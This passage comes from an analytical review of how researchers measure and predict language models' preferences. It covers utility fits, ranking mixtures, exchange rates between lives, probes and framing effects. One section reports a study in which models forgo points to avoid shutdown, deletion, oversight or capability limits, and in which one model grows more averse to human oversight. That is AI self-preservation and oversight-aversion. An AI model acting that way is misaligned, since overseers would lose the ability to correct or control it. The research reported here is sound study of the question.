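The excess over chance is modest. With instructions and order held fixed, it averages 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points per triple on the moral dilemmas, depending on the model. The smallest excess overall is 0.02 points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. These averages include many triples that don't violate the rule, so individual violations can be much larger.

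Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences can explain the violations, whatever the noise. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because a Thurstonian model with unequal variances can also break the strong rule. The cycle from GPT-OSS 20B is evidence against a single scale with either equal or unequal noise, but the average shortfall also includes violations that unequal noise could explain. The test is also approximate, because Borda counts substitute best for the hidden scores when those scores are close together.

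### Several rankings at once

The explanation that Chawla and colleagues favor, a mixture of several consistent rankings, can reproduce the frequencies that a single scale could not fit in the worked example. If a chooser draws a ranking at random for each question, with A-B-C drawn 50% of the time, C-A-B and B-C-A 20% each, and A-C-B 10%, then A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. A mixture can even produce a cycle. If A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are each drawn a third of the time, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that votes can produce such cycles even when every voter is consistent, and Condorcet later formalized the point.

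The statistical model they fit is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with some added coin flipping. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\, \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}} \right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of components, or separate sets of scores. The language model uses component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Within that component, it picks one of the two options at random with equal probability in a fraction $\alpha_k$ of cases, and otherwise chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores $\theta_{ik}$ and $\theta_{jk}$. The $\alpha_k$ term allows for a model that picks at random instead of judging a hard dilemma.

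A mixture of rankings can fit many patterns of choices, but not all. The rates at which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can't add up to more than 200%, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three. If all three rates were 90%, no mixture of rankings could fit them.

The fit allows up to five components and starts from an assumption that favors few. To summarize the result, the researchers calculate an effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 3 if three components share it equally. A 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. Rounded to one decimal, the estimates are:

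| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks estimates for which the fitting algorithm did not converge properly. Values near 5 are also doubtful, since 5 is the maximum the fit allows. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

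One component is enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas, where it tends to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. Fitting its choices on jokes takes about three, so a model that follows one ranking on one subject may not do so on another.

In eight of the 28 cases, including that one, a single component is enough. Yet when the instructions and order are fixed, the violation test rejects a single noisy ranking in all eight. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the excess shortfall averages 3.3 points. Several rankings can't explain the violations there, but unequal noise might, or the model might weigh different features in different pairs.

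### What the mixture adds on held-out pairs

The five-component mixture has several times as many parameters as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so a closer fit to known answers would be little evidence that it predicts new ones better. Chawla and colleagues compared squared errors on held-out pairs for plain Bradley–Terry, Bradley–Terry with coin flips, and the mixture.

The mixture does at least as well as both simpler versions in most cases. It helps most on half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and makes little or no difference on jokes and cities. The researchers write that it does better where the data have several components, but their own counts only loosely support this. They find more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes and for at least four on cities, so extra components don't always improve predictions.

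The comparison also leaves out the Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item. This model has only about twice as many parameters as plain Bradley–Terry, and it can fit some violations of the strong rule. If it closed most of the gap, the case for several rankings would be weaker. But it would still fail on triples like the one from GPT-OSS 20B, because it can't produce cycles in the underlying choice rates.

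### What the components might be

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model learns many perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts", from the millions of people who wrote its training text and the annotators whose feedback shaped it later. Human answers to the same moral dilemmas make this idea somewhat plausible. The largest component of those answers, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting vulnerable people, and its ranking is similar to Gemma 4 31B's (rank correlation 0.68). A second, with 26%, favors protecting doctors, executives and other high-status people. A third is unrelated to Gemma's ranking.

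The components of the language models are often harder to interpret. One of Gemma 3 12B's two main components favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers, which matches no recognizable moral view. Fitting several models' answers to factual questions also takes more than one component. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's components rank Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third, while the largest ranks it 41st. This difference reflects confusion about Denver rather than a second system of values, so a component found by the fit isn't necessarily a set of values.

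The researchers use "preferences" to mean that the choices look as if they came from rankings, and make no claim about what happens inside the model. They acknowledge that nothing outside the fit has confirmed the components, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. They also note that their method can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise. If the scores of all high-status people tend to rise and fall together from one answer to the next, the choices will look as though one ranking favored status and another didn't.

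The fit uses only the total number of wins in each pair, and the model answers each question separately. No one observes a language model answering a series of questions from one component, so the rankings are inferred from how the totals vary across pairs. The totals also combine answers given under different instructions, some of which tell the model to play a role such as a professional comedian, so some components may partly reflect those instructions.

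### How both results can be true

A utility function can predict the winner in more than 90% of pairs even if several rankings produce the answers. According to *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a single Bradley–Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs orders the items by their Borda counts when choices depend on something the fit can't observe, such as which ranking is in use. In the example with four rankings, A wins 70% of its comparisons on average, B 45% and C 35%, so the fit ranks them in that order and predicts the right winner in every pair.

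High accuracy and rare cycles thus show that the majority choices mostly follow one order, but not that a single ranking lies behind the individual answers. The violations that Chawla and colleagues found mostly appear in how often a model picks each option. Mazeika and colleagues discard these frequencies when they score accuracy, and Zhou and Ackerman ask their questions at temperature zero, where repeated answers barely vary.

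The studies also differ in their models and items. Mazeika and colleagues found cycle rates below 1% only in their largest models, while Chawla and colleagues tested no model above 35 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of \$10, so one option is clearly better in many pairs. Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas all pit one person against another. They dropped six of the 60 people because human choices separated those six cleanly from the rest, which left the more contested cases.

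Some of the seven models, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, write out their reasoning before they choose. The reasoning can differ from one answer to the next and lead to different choices, which would look like a mixture of rankings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B doesn't write out its reasoning first and also has more than one component on all four sets.

Whether a single utility function is good enough depends on what someone wants to predict. In the example with four rankings, it predicts that C beats A 27% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. That error is harmless for ranking a model's priorities, but it would be serious for a developer estimating how many of a million users will get the less common answer.

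## Predicting choices about outcomes that were never compared

To score an outcome that was never compared, a researcher needs a rule that calculates its utility from other information, such as the amount of a good it contains, the probabilities of its possible results, its other features, or the language model's internal activity while reading its description. Each rule adds an assumption that the original comparisons may not have tested.

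### Amounts and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to quantities, giving $N$ units of good $X$ a utility of $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$. The constant $b_X$ is therefore the utility of a single unit, and every doubling of $N$ adds the same utility, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

Two such curves give an exchange rate. $M$ units of good $Y$ are worth as much as $N$ units of $X$ when

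$$a_Y \ln M + b_Y = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Solving for $M$ gives

$$M = N^{a_X/a_Y}\; e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a_Y}$$

If the two slopes are equal, the ratio $M/N$ is the same at every quantity. Otherwise it changes with $N$.

In the earlier wetland example, 10 acres had a utility of 1.0 and 100 acres 1.8. Suppose 10 and 100 acres of replanted oak wood have utilities of 0.8 and 1.8. The logarithmic curves through these points have slopes of 0.347 for wetland and 0.434 for wood, and constants of 0.2 and −0.2. Ten acres of wetland are worth about 16 acres of wood, 100 acres of each are worth the same, and 1,000 acres of wetland are worth about 630 acres of wood. The curves predict that the model will choose 1,000 acres of wood over 1,000 acres of wetland, although wood never had the higher utility at any quantity in the data. This prediction depends on both curves staying logarithmic beyond 100 acres.

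Mazeika and colleagues calculate from such curves that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life, though other researchers dispute whether such rates hold when the questions are reworded. An exchange rate of 10 can reflect a weak preference. If the curves have equal slopes, the difference in utility between one life in Japan and one in the United States equals the difference between ten lives and one within the same country. If a tenfold increase in lives adds 0.8 to the utility and every outcome has a noise of $\sigma = 1$, the Thurstonian model predicts that GPT-4o picks the life in Japan over the one in the United States 71% of the time. If a tenfold increase adds only 0.1, the exchange rate is still 10, but the predicted frequency is 53%.

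Mazeika and colleagues support the log curve by showing how closely it fits the utilities they estimated it from, which is weaker evidence than a test on new quantities. They drop any good whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 on the utility scale, which is enough to make an estimate of an equivalent amount of wetland wrong by a factor of 1.9.

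Predictions about delayed rewards also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between \$1,000 now and \$500 to \$30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then estimated the amount at each delay that a model values as much as \$1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve, whose monthly discount shrinks as the delay grows, fits GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve, which discounts by the same percentage every month, fits them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improves with scale and the exponential fit gets worse. If a model values \$2,000 in one year as much as \$1,000 now, an exponential curve predicts that the equivalent amount in five years is \$32,000, while a standard hyperbolic curve predicts \$6,000.

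### Trade-offs that vary in intensity

A log curve also assumes that utility keeps moving in one direction as the amount grows. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested a similar assumption for events that would affect an AI system. They had eight models play a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt sets the goal of maximizing points but attaches a penalty to picking 3. Depending on the version, the penalty is reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 3 has no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

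For each model and threat, the researchers fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(3)}{1-P(3)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r$$

where $r$ is the intensity. The model picks 3 half the time at $r = -\beta_0/\beta_1$, the switching point. This is a kind of exchange rate between the threat and the extra points.

Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and 15 of those had a switching point between 0 and 10. The researchers then sorted all 48 by the size and smoothness of the change: one showed a gradual trade-off, four switched at a threshold, 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none. They count only the gradual trade-off and the four threshold switches as coherent, and conclude that current systems lack a unified preference structure.

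The count of five probably understates how consistent the models are. A model counts only if its rate of picking its main option moves in one direction across all 11 levels. With 50 answers per level, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the measured rate will often rise somewhere even if the true rate falls steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranges from 0% to 100% as capability restrictions vary, yet this counts as a weak trade-off under the scheme. A model that picks 3 every time, as the prompt instructs, shows no trade-off even though its preferences are perfectly consistent.

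The results are better evidence that a model's response to one threat doesn't predict its response to another. Claude Opus 4.1 stops picking 3 as soon as there is any chance of deletion, but no length of shutdown changes its choice. The fitted curves also extrapolate badly. GPT-5's switching point for shutdown is 12.3, which is above the top of the scale, where 10 stands for the longest shutdown imaginable.

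To check whether the models were only protecting their ability to earn points later, Mikaelson and colleagues also ran a version that told them this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o's switching point for oversight fell from 7.3 to 3.8, so it became more averse to oversight when there were no future rounds. GPT-5's aversion to capability restrictions lost statistical significance, which the researchers read as partial support for that explanation. But they collected only 10 answers per level in this version, so few that an effect of unchanged size would also have narrowly lost significance.

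### Gambles

A gamble between familiar outcomes is also a new outcome. Under the expected utility property, its utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\, U(o_i)$$

Here $L$ is the gamble (decision theorists call it a lottery), and $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$. If \$0 has a utility of −1 and \$100 has a utility of 1, a 50% chance of \$100 should have a utility of 0, and a 75% chance should have 0.5. If the property held, 500 fitted utilities would predict the value of all 124,750 fifty-fifty gambles between two of the outcomes, without asking the model more questions.

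Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare gambles with other options, fitted a utility to each gamble from these choices, and compared that utility with the value from the formula. The average size of the gap (the mean absolute error) shrinks as models get larger. They also tested implicit lotteries, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", where the model must infer each candidate's probability. The error shrinks for these too, and its correlation with MMLU score is −0.68.

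The average error needs to be compared with the typical gap between prizes, because even a model that only places each gamble somewhere between its two prizes will have a small error when the prizes are close together. Its error can't exceed 1 on a fifty-fifty gamble between −1 and 1, or 0.05 on one between 0 and 0.1.

The test is also demanding because it combines two ways of measuring utility. Decision theorists usually derive the spacing between utilities from choices between gambles, whereas a Thurstonian fit derives it from how inconsistently the model chooses between outcomes. The two spacings may differ, so a model could follow expected utility theory exactly and still fail this test. If the error is small relative to the gaps between prizes, how often the model chooses one sure outcome over another helps predict its choices under risk.

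### Whether models value means for their ends

The same arithmetic can link an action to its likely results. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios with two starting states and two final states, and gave each starting state a probability of leading to each final one. Mathematicians call such a system a Markov process. If a model values a starting state only as a means, its utility should be

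$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, R(s')$$

where $R(s')$ is the value of final state $s'$ and $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of reaching it from $s$. Suppose a promotion is worth 2 and no promotion −1. If working hard gives a 70% chance of promotion, its value is 1.1, and if coasting gives 20%, its value is −0.4.

The researchers looked for the final values that best reproduce the model's utilities for all four states, and called the remaining error the instrumentality loss. This loss fell substantially as models got larger, but stayed high when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely. They take this as evidence that models value some states as means to an end.

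Both results have a simpler explanation. A model might rate hard work and promotion highly without valuing hard work as a route to promotion, perhaps because people write approvingly about both. Its utilities would then fit the realistic probabilities, under which good starting states lead to good outcomes, but not the reversed ones. To rule this out, a test would need starting states with no appeal of their own, such as pressing a blue or a green button, so that their utilities could come only from the outcomes they lead to.

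### Adding up features

Most outcomes differ in more than quantity or probability. Economists often estimate a value for each feature of an outcome and add the values up, which lets them score any new combination of known features.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms vary in seven features, including price, which makes 480 possible rooms. The researchers paired them at random into 240 choices and fitted a logit model, a random utility model with the same kind of noise as Bradley–Terry. The willingness to pay for a feature is the price increase that exactly cancels its benefit:

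$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the utility that feature $k$ adds, and $\beta_{\text{price}}$, which is normally negative, is the change in utility per Hong Kong dollar. The table compares the estimates for three models with those from a 2015 survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, all in Hong Kong dollars.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
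|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

If two rooms differ only in club access and price, the fit predicts that GPT-4o will pay HK\$1,200 extra for the club but not HK\$1,600. Seven coefficients and a constant for option order predict a choice for each of the 114,960 possible pairs of rooms.

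Reusens and colleagues did not test these predictions on held-out choices, because they wanted to explain the models' decisions rather than forecast them. Their measure of fit, which is 0 for a statistical model that ignores the features and 1 for a perfect fit, is 0.63 for Llama, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini. When they shuffled the 480 rooms into new pairs and repeated the estimation, Gemini's prices stayed similar except the one for the room's floor, GPT-4o's changed more, and Llama's changed most. This suggests that Gemini's prices would predict choices between new pairs of rooms best, but the reshuffling doesn't test that directly.

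Some of the willingness-to-pay estimates are extrapolations. No two rooms differ in price by more than HK\$1,600, so Llama's estimate for club access is larger than any price difference it was shown. When the prompt describes the user as a business traveler whose company pays for everything, Gemini's estimate for club access rises to HK\$92,562. The formula divides by the price coefficient, so the estimate becomes very large when price barely affects a model's choices. When the user is a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chooses the cheaper room, and its willingness to pay cannot be calculated.

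A feature's price also depends on how the prompt describes the feature. Removing a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club roughly halved its price for all three models. The researchers excluded four smaller models from their results because the models favored whichever room came first, made choices that the utility function fitted poorly, or seemed to prefer higher prices.

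Buchanan and Foster use an even simpler formula for investment portfolios:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is a portfolio's expected return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, both in percent, and $\beta$ measures risk aversion. All 12 models tested are risk averse, with $\beta$ between about 0.003 and 0.011. The formula favors a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40% over one with 5% and 10% if $\beta$ is below about 0.0043. It therefore predicts that Qwen 3 14B, with a $\beta$ of 0.003, will pick the riskier portfolio and that GPT-4o, with a $\beta$ of 0.007, will pick the safer one.

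For the seven open-weight models, the formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps between the two answers. Buchanan and Foster also plot the fitted curves against a wider grid of portfolios and find that they roughly separate the ones a model prefers from the ones it rejects. Their clearest test on menus left out of training uses two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to follow the formula. On those menus, they recovered a $\beta$ of 0.00456 for the copy with a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for the copy with a target of 0.0001. This shows that a model can learn such a utility function and apply it to new portfolios, but it is not evidence that the choices of a model without this training follow the formula equally well.

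The formula also implies that, for the most risk-averse model, Ministral 3 8B, raising a portfolio's expected return above about 44% makes it worse, even if the risk stays the same. This problem doesn't arise for the portfolios in the study, whose expected returns go no higher than 18%.

Adding a third option causes errors much sooner. Under the random utility model, the odds between two portfolios should not change when a clearly inferior third one is added. Buchanan and Foster measure this with an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.92, meaning the odds shift by about 17%, while Gemma 4 31B scores 0.12, meaning they shift by a factor of about 15. The two portfolios mostly keep their order, so utilities fitted to pairs may still predict the favorite from a longer menu, but not how often the model picks it.

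Wang and colleagues apply the additive method to less clear-cut features. They report scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A question loses 310 points if the user probably wouldn't welcome an honest answer, so the method predicts that a model will pick it over an otherwise identical question only about 14% of the time. If the question also offers a lot of room to be helpful, it gains 204 points, and the prediction rises to 35%.

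To score a new question, someone first has to decide which features it has. The 20 models that labeled the questions agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Feature scores based on a model's own labels correlated only 0.64 with scores based on the consensus labels. Questions about hotel rooms and portfolios avoid this problem because their wording specifies the features.

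### Reading a utility from the model's activations

A probe removes the need to label features. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns the list into a predicted utility by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat{U} = w \cdot x + c$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, and $c$ a constant. The researcher chooses the weights so that the formula reproduces the fitted utilities of known outcomes. Text describing a new outcome also produces activations, so the probe can score that outcome before the model has compared it with anything. The score is useful only if the model represents the value of new and known outcomes similarly.

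Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, probes of this kind predict choices nearly as well as separately fitted utilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a stricter test, which keeps whole items out of training. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, chose which of two tasks to complete. The researchers trained a probe on the utilities of 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to tune it, and tested it on another 1,000.

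The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities on the new tasks is 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left out an entire topic, such as coding or fiction, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed, the probe puts two random new tasks in the same order as the fitted utilities do about 83% of the time for Gemma and 89% for Qwen. For tasks on unseen topics, it does so about 81% and 84% of the time. Accuracy on actual choices is probably a little lower, because the fitted utilities also mispredict some choices.

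Both probes also beat the formula based on a text embedding, so the activations contain information about preferences beyond what can be readily extracted from the text alone. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used 10,000 tasks and found almost the same accuracy, with correlations of 0.86 on new tasks and 0.82 on new topics.

A probe can also follow a change in preferences without retraining. After a prompt such as "you adore cheese", its scores for tasks involving cheese rise, and across many such prompts its predictions correlate at about 0.95 with the actual shifts in choice. A list of fitted utilities can't do this, because each number stays fixed until someone repeats the comparisons.

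The probe does much worse when the whole character changes. The researchers asked Gemma to play an evil persona, whose utilities correlate slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicts the evil persona's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24. This is evidence that the two personas share some internal representation of value, since predicting the assistant's preferences would have given a negative correlation. The forecast is still poor, because it would put two random tasks in the right order only about 58% of the time.

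*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the internal directions representing traits such as assertiveness differ from persona to persona. It predicts that probes will become less reliable as a model moves away from its default character. This evidence concerns traits rather than utilities, but it fits the weak result for the evil persona.

A probe can predict choices well even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction to make them. To test whether Gemma uses it, the researchers steered the model by adding the direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The earlier report had found only a weak effect from steering.

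This is good evidence that the direction can influence choices, but it may represent something broader than preference. The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, although it wasn't trained to. Steering changes Gemma's choices most at layer 23, while the probe predicts its preferences best at layer 32.

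## Whether the predictions survive new wording and context

Even for outcomes a model has already compared, a prediction can fail because someone asks the question differently. The answer may depend on which option comes first (an order effect), on whether the options are called A and B or 1 and 2 (a label effect), or on how the question is phrased (a wording or framing effect). It may also depend on the surrounding text, such as a role the model has to play (a context effect). Adding these to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

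$$\ln\frac{P(x \succ y)}{P(y \succ x)} = (\theta_x - \theta_y) + b + (c_x - c_y)$$

where $b$ is the pull toward the position or label that $x$ happens to have, and $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the amounts by which the wording or context raises or lowers the appeal of each outcome. Swapping the two options reverses the sign of $b$, so a researcher can cancel it. No reordering cancels $c_x - c_y$. A context that makes every outcome equally more appealing does no harm, but one that favors $y$ by more than the original gap reverses the preference.

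### How averaging over both orders can hide a preference

Suppose a model's utility for a kayak is 1 higher than for a parrot, so that it would pick the kayak 73% of the time if order had no effect. Suppose it also has a habit of favoring the first option, which adds 4 to that option's log-odds. It then picks the kayak 99% of the time when the kayak comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.08. Averaging these rates removes the habit, but also more than nine-tenths of the preference. Estimating the habit as a separate term, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this. The log-odds in the two orders are 5 and −3, which average to the true gap of 1.

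Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a sign of indifference. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between \$3,000 and a car, and it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. At \$10,000 it always takes the money, and at \$1,000 it always takes the car. But a constant bias toward "A" would produce the same pattern if the model did prefer one option at \$3,000, but by less than the bias. Under either explanation, averaging the two orders preserves large differences in utility. It may erase small ones, because every sum that gets an "A" in both orders looks exactly as good as the car.

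### Stable utilities, unstable exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stay stable under superficial changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed punctuation and capitalization, added typos, and rephrased the question as "Which of these choices would you select?" They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long, unrelated software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. In a separate check, the utilities of seven outcomes barely changed as more of the software material appeared in the prompt.

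These results are useful for predicting broad priorities. However, none of the changes gives the model a new role or a new reason to choose, so the tests mostly leave out context effects that could favor one outcome over another. A high correlation across 500 very different outcomes can also hide shifts in preference that matter for particular comparisons.

Exchange rates can be fragile even when the utilities look robust. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording moves each one up or down at random by a typical 0.3. The old and new utilities still have a correlation of 0.96, but the gap between two outcomes changes by a typical 0.42. Now suppose the whole utility curve for each country's lives shifts this way. If a tenfold increase in lives adds 0.8 to the utility, the exchange rate between two countries typically changes by a factor of about 3.4. If a tenfold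 increase adds only 0.1, the exchange rate typically changes by a factor of more than 17,000.

### The dispute over the value of lives

The exchange rates between lives became the original study's best-known result. By this measure, GPT-4o values lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues call this a deeply ingrained bias and note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

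A critic who reran some of the experiments argued that the models had understood the question differently from the researchers. The prompt presents the two options as observations about the state of the world, so a model may be choosing the news it prefers. Unlike a trade-off between lives, news that ten patients in Nigeria have recovered doesn't imply that anyone died elsewhere. The estimates changed considerably when the critic tried other framings.

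One of the original researchers replied that they had not meant the outcomes to exclude each other, and that a prompt saying only one can happen describes different states of the world. Adding "who would otherwise die" to the descriptions had made little difference to the utilities. This reply reasonably defends the fit but weakens the interpretation, because if the outcomes are not alternatives, the exchange rates don't show whose lives the model would sacrifice to save others. The researcher also acknowledged that the models have no single utility function across contexts, and reported that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

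In an October 2025 re-measurement of newer models with a similar method, some orderings held, other differences shrank, and a few orderings reversed. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked religious groups much as GPT-4o had, with Jews and Muslims at the top and Christians at the bottom, although its ratios were smaller for religion than for race. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but still valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. DeepSeek V3.1 placed atheists among the less valued groups, whereas GPT-4o had valued them far above Christians.

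A comparison within one model shows the effect of wording better than these differences between models do. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other group in the immigration set and "illegal aliens" below every group except immigration officers, although the two phrases refer to largely the same people. A utility fitted to one phrase would badly mispredict choices about the other, which suggests that the model responds at least partly to the tone of the description.

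### When the model can say "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking of countries depends on forced choice. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries, using every pair in both orders, on a four-point scale that forced it to lean toward one country and on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o again favored some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it answered "no preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale. Utilities fitted to the forced answers would have predicted a ranking on the five-point scale, where the model gave only ties.

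Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking comes largely from how the question is asked. But if GPT-4o were indifferent, its forced answers should also have averaged out to ties once both orders were counted. Instead, they consistently favor certain countries. GPT-4o may have a preference too weak to report when it has a neutral option, or one that its training discourages it from reporting. Testing unequal numbers of lives would help distinguish these possibilities from equal valuation, because a model that values all lives equally should choose to save ten people in the United States over one in Japan, even when it can answer "no preference". The experiment also averages ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so it reproduces the inequality between countries but not the exchange rates.

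The same paper reports a broader test with five models and 180 survey questions about social and political opinions. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of people in 15 countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Averaging over both orders would remove much of the order effect, so that effect is less of a problem for utilities fitted to both orders.

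In another experiment, models rated 600 pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to convey opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The pairs covered six such contrasts. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected five of them. Asking for reasons before the rating affected three and caused the largest shifts. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side and telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach each affected three as well. Khan and colleagues regard the change of role as trivial, but a manager and an applicant want different things from a cover letter, so some change in the ratings is reasonable. The effects of the rating scale and of separate ratings are harder to justify.

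### The same payoffs in a different story

A role or a story can change a model's choice even when the money at stake stays the same. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of the dictator game. Player A offers a share $p$ of a pot of money to player B. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing.

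The researchers varied whether the model advised player A or acted as player A, and whether the prompt described the game in the third person or addressed the model directly. Their regressions imply these average offers when the model doesn't have to give reasons:

| Model | Advises player A | Plays A, third person | Plays A, addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
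| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A utility function fitted to Scout's advice would therefore predict Scout's own play badly, while one fitted to OLMo 2's advice would predict OLMo 2's play well. The size of the pot made almost no difference for any model. Scout's behavior isn't necessarily inconsistent, since an adviser should serve a client's interests and a player has no client.

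Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount of $p$ on a position worth \$100,000, or sell it at full price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure, but both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Across several such disguises, offers generally moved toward zero as the other party became more anonymous and the scenario became less like sharing a pot. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened partly because the disguise seems to prevent them from recognizing the game. In the original version, they often mention research on how people play it. Some of the apparent fairness may therefore reflect knowledge of how people usually behave in such experiments.

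Other changes of context had much less effect on most models. The researchers told models to respond as one of 60 fictional people, each with an occupation, a home town and a personality. The character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the six other models tested. Anyone using a fitted utility in a new context therefore needs to know which kinds of context matter for that model.

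There is also some evidence that a model's internal contrast between fairness and self-interest carries over from one story to the other, even though its offers do not. Cook and colleagues compared a model's activations when the prompt for the currency trade called it "rationally optimizing" and when it called it "fair and equitable". They then added the difference to the activations during the original game. Adding it in one direction moved offers toward zero, and adding it in the other moved them toward an even split, including for Gemma 3 when the added difference was large enough.

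### A reason to buy the better product

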